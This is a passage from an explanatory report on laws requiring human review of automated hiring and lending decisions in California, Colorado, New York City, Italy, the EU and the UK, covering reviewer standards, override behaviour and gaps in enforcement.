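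The California rules don't apply to a company that meets this test. Other companies must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. An employer doesn't have to offer either option if it uses the system only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The rules also apply only to businesses above certain sizes, and the privacy law behind them exempts much of the data that lenders collect under federal financial privacy law.

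Colorado defines the reviewer's job in the most detail. Its *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the reviewer to have authority to "approve, modify, or override" the decision. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output and its limitations. They must also consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

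Primary evidence would presumably include a payslip or a work sample. A reviewer who looks only at the score and the model's listed reasons would not meet the requirement, even if she thought hard about them. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) gives the similar example of a reviewer who confirms an AI system's result without independently evaluating the candidate's qualifications.

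The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, published in August 2026, required the reviewer to be someone who did not make the original decision. According to Seyfarth, the draft also required reviewers, where feasible, to be able to do the review without the tool's help. This would protect their independence but make their reviews somewhat less accurate if the tool is better than they are.

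None of these definitions requires the reviewer to be good at spotting the model's mistakes. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study knew how accurate their AI was, read each application and made the final choice, so an employer could argue that their involvement met California's test. Yet when the AI was 85% accurate, most of their overrides were wrong. A recruiter who overrode that AI only five times in 100 applications, and was right each time, would have made far fewer mistakes, but an investigator might think that recruiter had defaulted to the output.

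An employer can protect such a recruiter by keeping evidence of what she checked. A note that she compared the candidate's claimed qualification with the certificate is better evidence of a real review than a high override rate.

### When a reviewer doesn't remove other duties

If a law exempts decisions that involve a human, companies have a reason to add reviewers even if the reviewers don't improve the decisions. Green has a similar worry, that oversight makes a flawed tool look acceptable. Colorado has largely removed the incentive to add reviewers just to avoid the law.

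Colorado's law applies whenever a system's output "materially influences" an important decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of an employer that ranks several hundred applicants with AI and mainly interviews those with the highest scores. The law can apply even when a manager interviews every candidate.

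An interim draft of Colorado's rules from October 2026 included a presumption to make it easier to prove that a tool had influenced a decision. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the draft presumed this if the decision-maker saw the tool's score or ranking and the decision matched it. The employer could try to show otherwise.

A Colorado employer or lender covered by the law must tell applicants that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain the system's role in the decision. The applicant can then have wrong data corrected and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correction covers data, such as a missed payment recorded in error, but not a score or a prediction, so someone who accepts the data but disputes the result has to ask for a review.

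In hiring, how much the right to human review helps applicants could depend on how "commercially reasonable" is interpreted. The pymetrics models rejected about 1,000 applicants for the average position. If one in ten asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the employer would spend 50 hours on one position and might fill the job before finishing the reviews.

Colorado adopted its final rules on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), whether a review is reasonable depends on factors including the harm to the applicant, the cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review on these grounds must support its refusal with specific evidence.

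Review on request also misses mistakes in the files of people who don't ask for it. A lender might refuse 300 applicants, 20 of whom have a mistake in their file that a careful reader would find. If one in ten of those 20 asks for a review, the reviewer sees two of the mistakes. If they are three times as likely to ask because they suspect something is wrong, the reviewer sees six, and the other 14 go uncorrected.

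Enforcement in Colorado is uncertain. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies will generally get 60 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs less than half of one full-time employee. The AI company xAI is also challenging the law in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the law, and the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court decides that request.

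Businesses have complained about the timetable too. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw objected that this promise doesn't bind future decisions.

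### New York City's test of discretion

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, a company's duties depend on how much its managers rely on a tool. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring and promotion. Before using one, an employer must get an independent audit of whether the tool favours some racial groups or one sex, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

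Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer that counts a score and an interview equally, and lets neither overrule the other, can conclude that the law doesn't apply.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for signs of compliance and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their managers kept enough discretion for the law not to apply. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, because each employer makes that judgement itself and doesn't have to publish it.

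In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied heavily on complaints, and candidates who don't know that a tool ranked them have little reason to complain.

The table compares the laws on whether human involvement takes a decision outside their rules.

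| Law | Covers | Can human involvement take a decision outside it? | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Hiring and credit | Yes, if meaningful | In force |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Most consumer loans up to €100,000 | No | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Hiring and credit | No | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| UK, Article 22A | Hiring and credit | Yes, if meaningful | In force |
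| California privacy rules | Mainly hiring | Yes, if it meets the three-part test | Compliance due 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Hiring and credit | No | Takes effect 1 January 2027, enforcement on hold |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | Yes, if people keep enough discretion | In force |

### Decisions these laws leave out

Some new laws protect employees better than job applicants. California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026 and in force from July 2027, covers only discipline and dismissal. According to National Law Review, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result, using the data behind it or other evidence such as a supervisor's evaluation. The statute doesn't define "primarily".

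Italy's Legislative Decree 179, in effect since 23 October 2026, covers final hiring decisions but excludes recruitment and selection, even when a candidate is eliminated at those stages. Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026) reports that final decisions on hiring, dismissal and performance must involve "effective and independent" human decision-making, a requirement that employees cannot waive. Decisions that breach it are void.

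An employer in Italy could therefore use software to cut 1,000 applicants to ten and have a manager choose among the ten. The decree would require a human decision about the finalists but not about the 990 applicants the software rejected, including any rejected by mistake. Those applicants may still have rights under Article 22 of the GDPR, which also applies in Italy.

High-side overrides get even less attention. The applicant who scored 690 was refused because the loan officer had heard that his employer was about to close. A person made that decision against the model's recommendation, so it wasn't solely automated, and Article 22 gives him no right to a second opinion. The presumption in Colorado's October draft wouldn't help him either, because the decision didn't match the score. If he lives in the EU, he can probably ask for a review under the credit directive, since his assessment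 involved automated processing. A US lender would at least have to give him its reasons under Regulation B. A job applicant whom a manager rejects despite a high score may have no such right, unless she can show discrimination.

### A chance to override, with little guidance on using it

Most of these laws are meant to ensure that somebody can override the model. Article 22 lets an applicant contest the decision, Article 14 will require systems to let people reverse their output, and Colorado's definition adds requirements for training and evidence. None of them specifies whether a long relationship with a customer is a good enough reason for a loan officer to approve someone who scored 640.

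That is partly sensible, because whether a reason predicts repayment depends on the lender's customers and on what its model already includes, and a legislature doesn't know either of these. But a law could still require companies to find out. Banking supervisors already do this under the Basel rules, which require banks to track how overridden ratings perform. Colorado requires companies to keep records for three years to show that they complied, but it doesn't require them to record how often reviewers overrode the model or how those decisions turned out.

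SB 947 comes closest to a rule about when to override. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the worker. In effect, the reviewer can reject an output simply because no other evidence supports it.

This rule makes sense for dismissal, where a mistake takes away someone's job and the employer can wait while it checks. It would work less well for loans. A prediction that an applicant has a 12% chance of default may be sound even if nothing in the applicant's own file corroborates it, because it is based on how thousands of earlier borrowers behaved. If a lender had to approve everyone whose risk an officer couldn't confirm independently, it would make many loans that lose money. Lenders could adopt a narrower rule that bars officers from refusing an applicant because of information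 they have found to be false.
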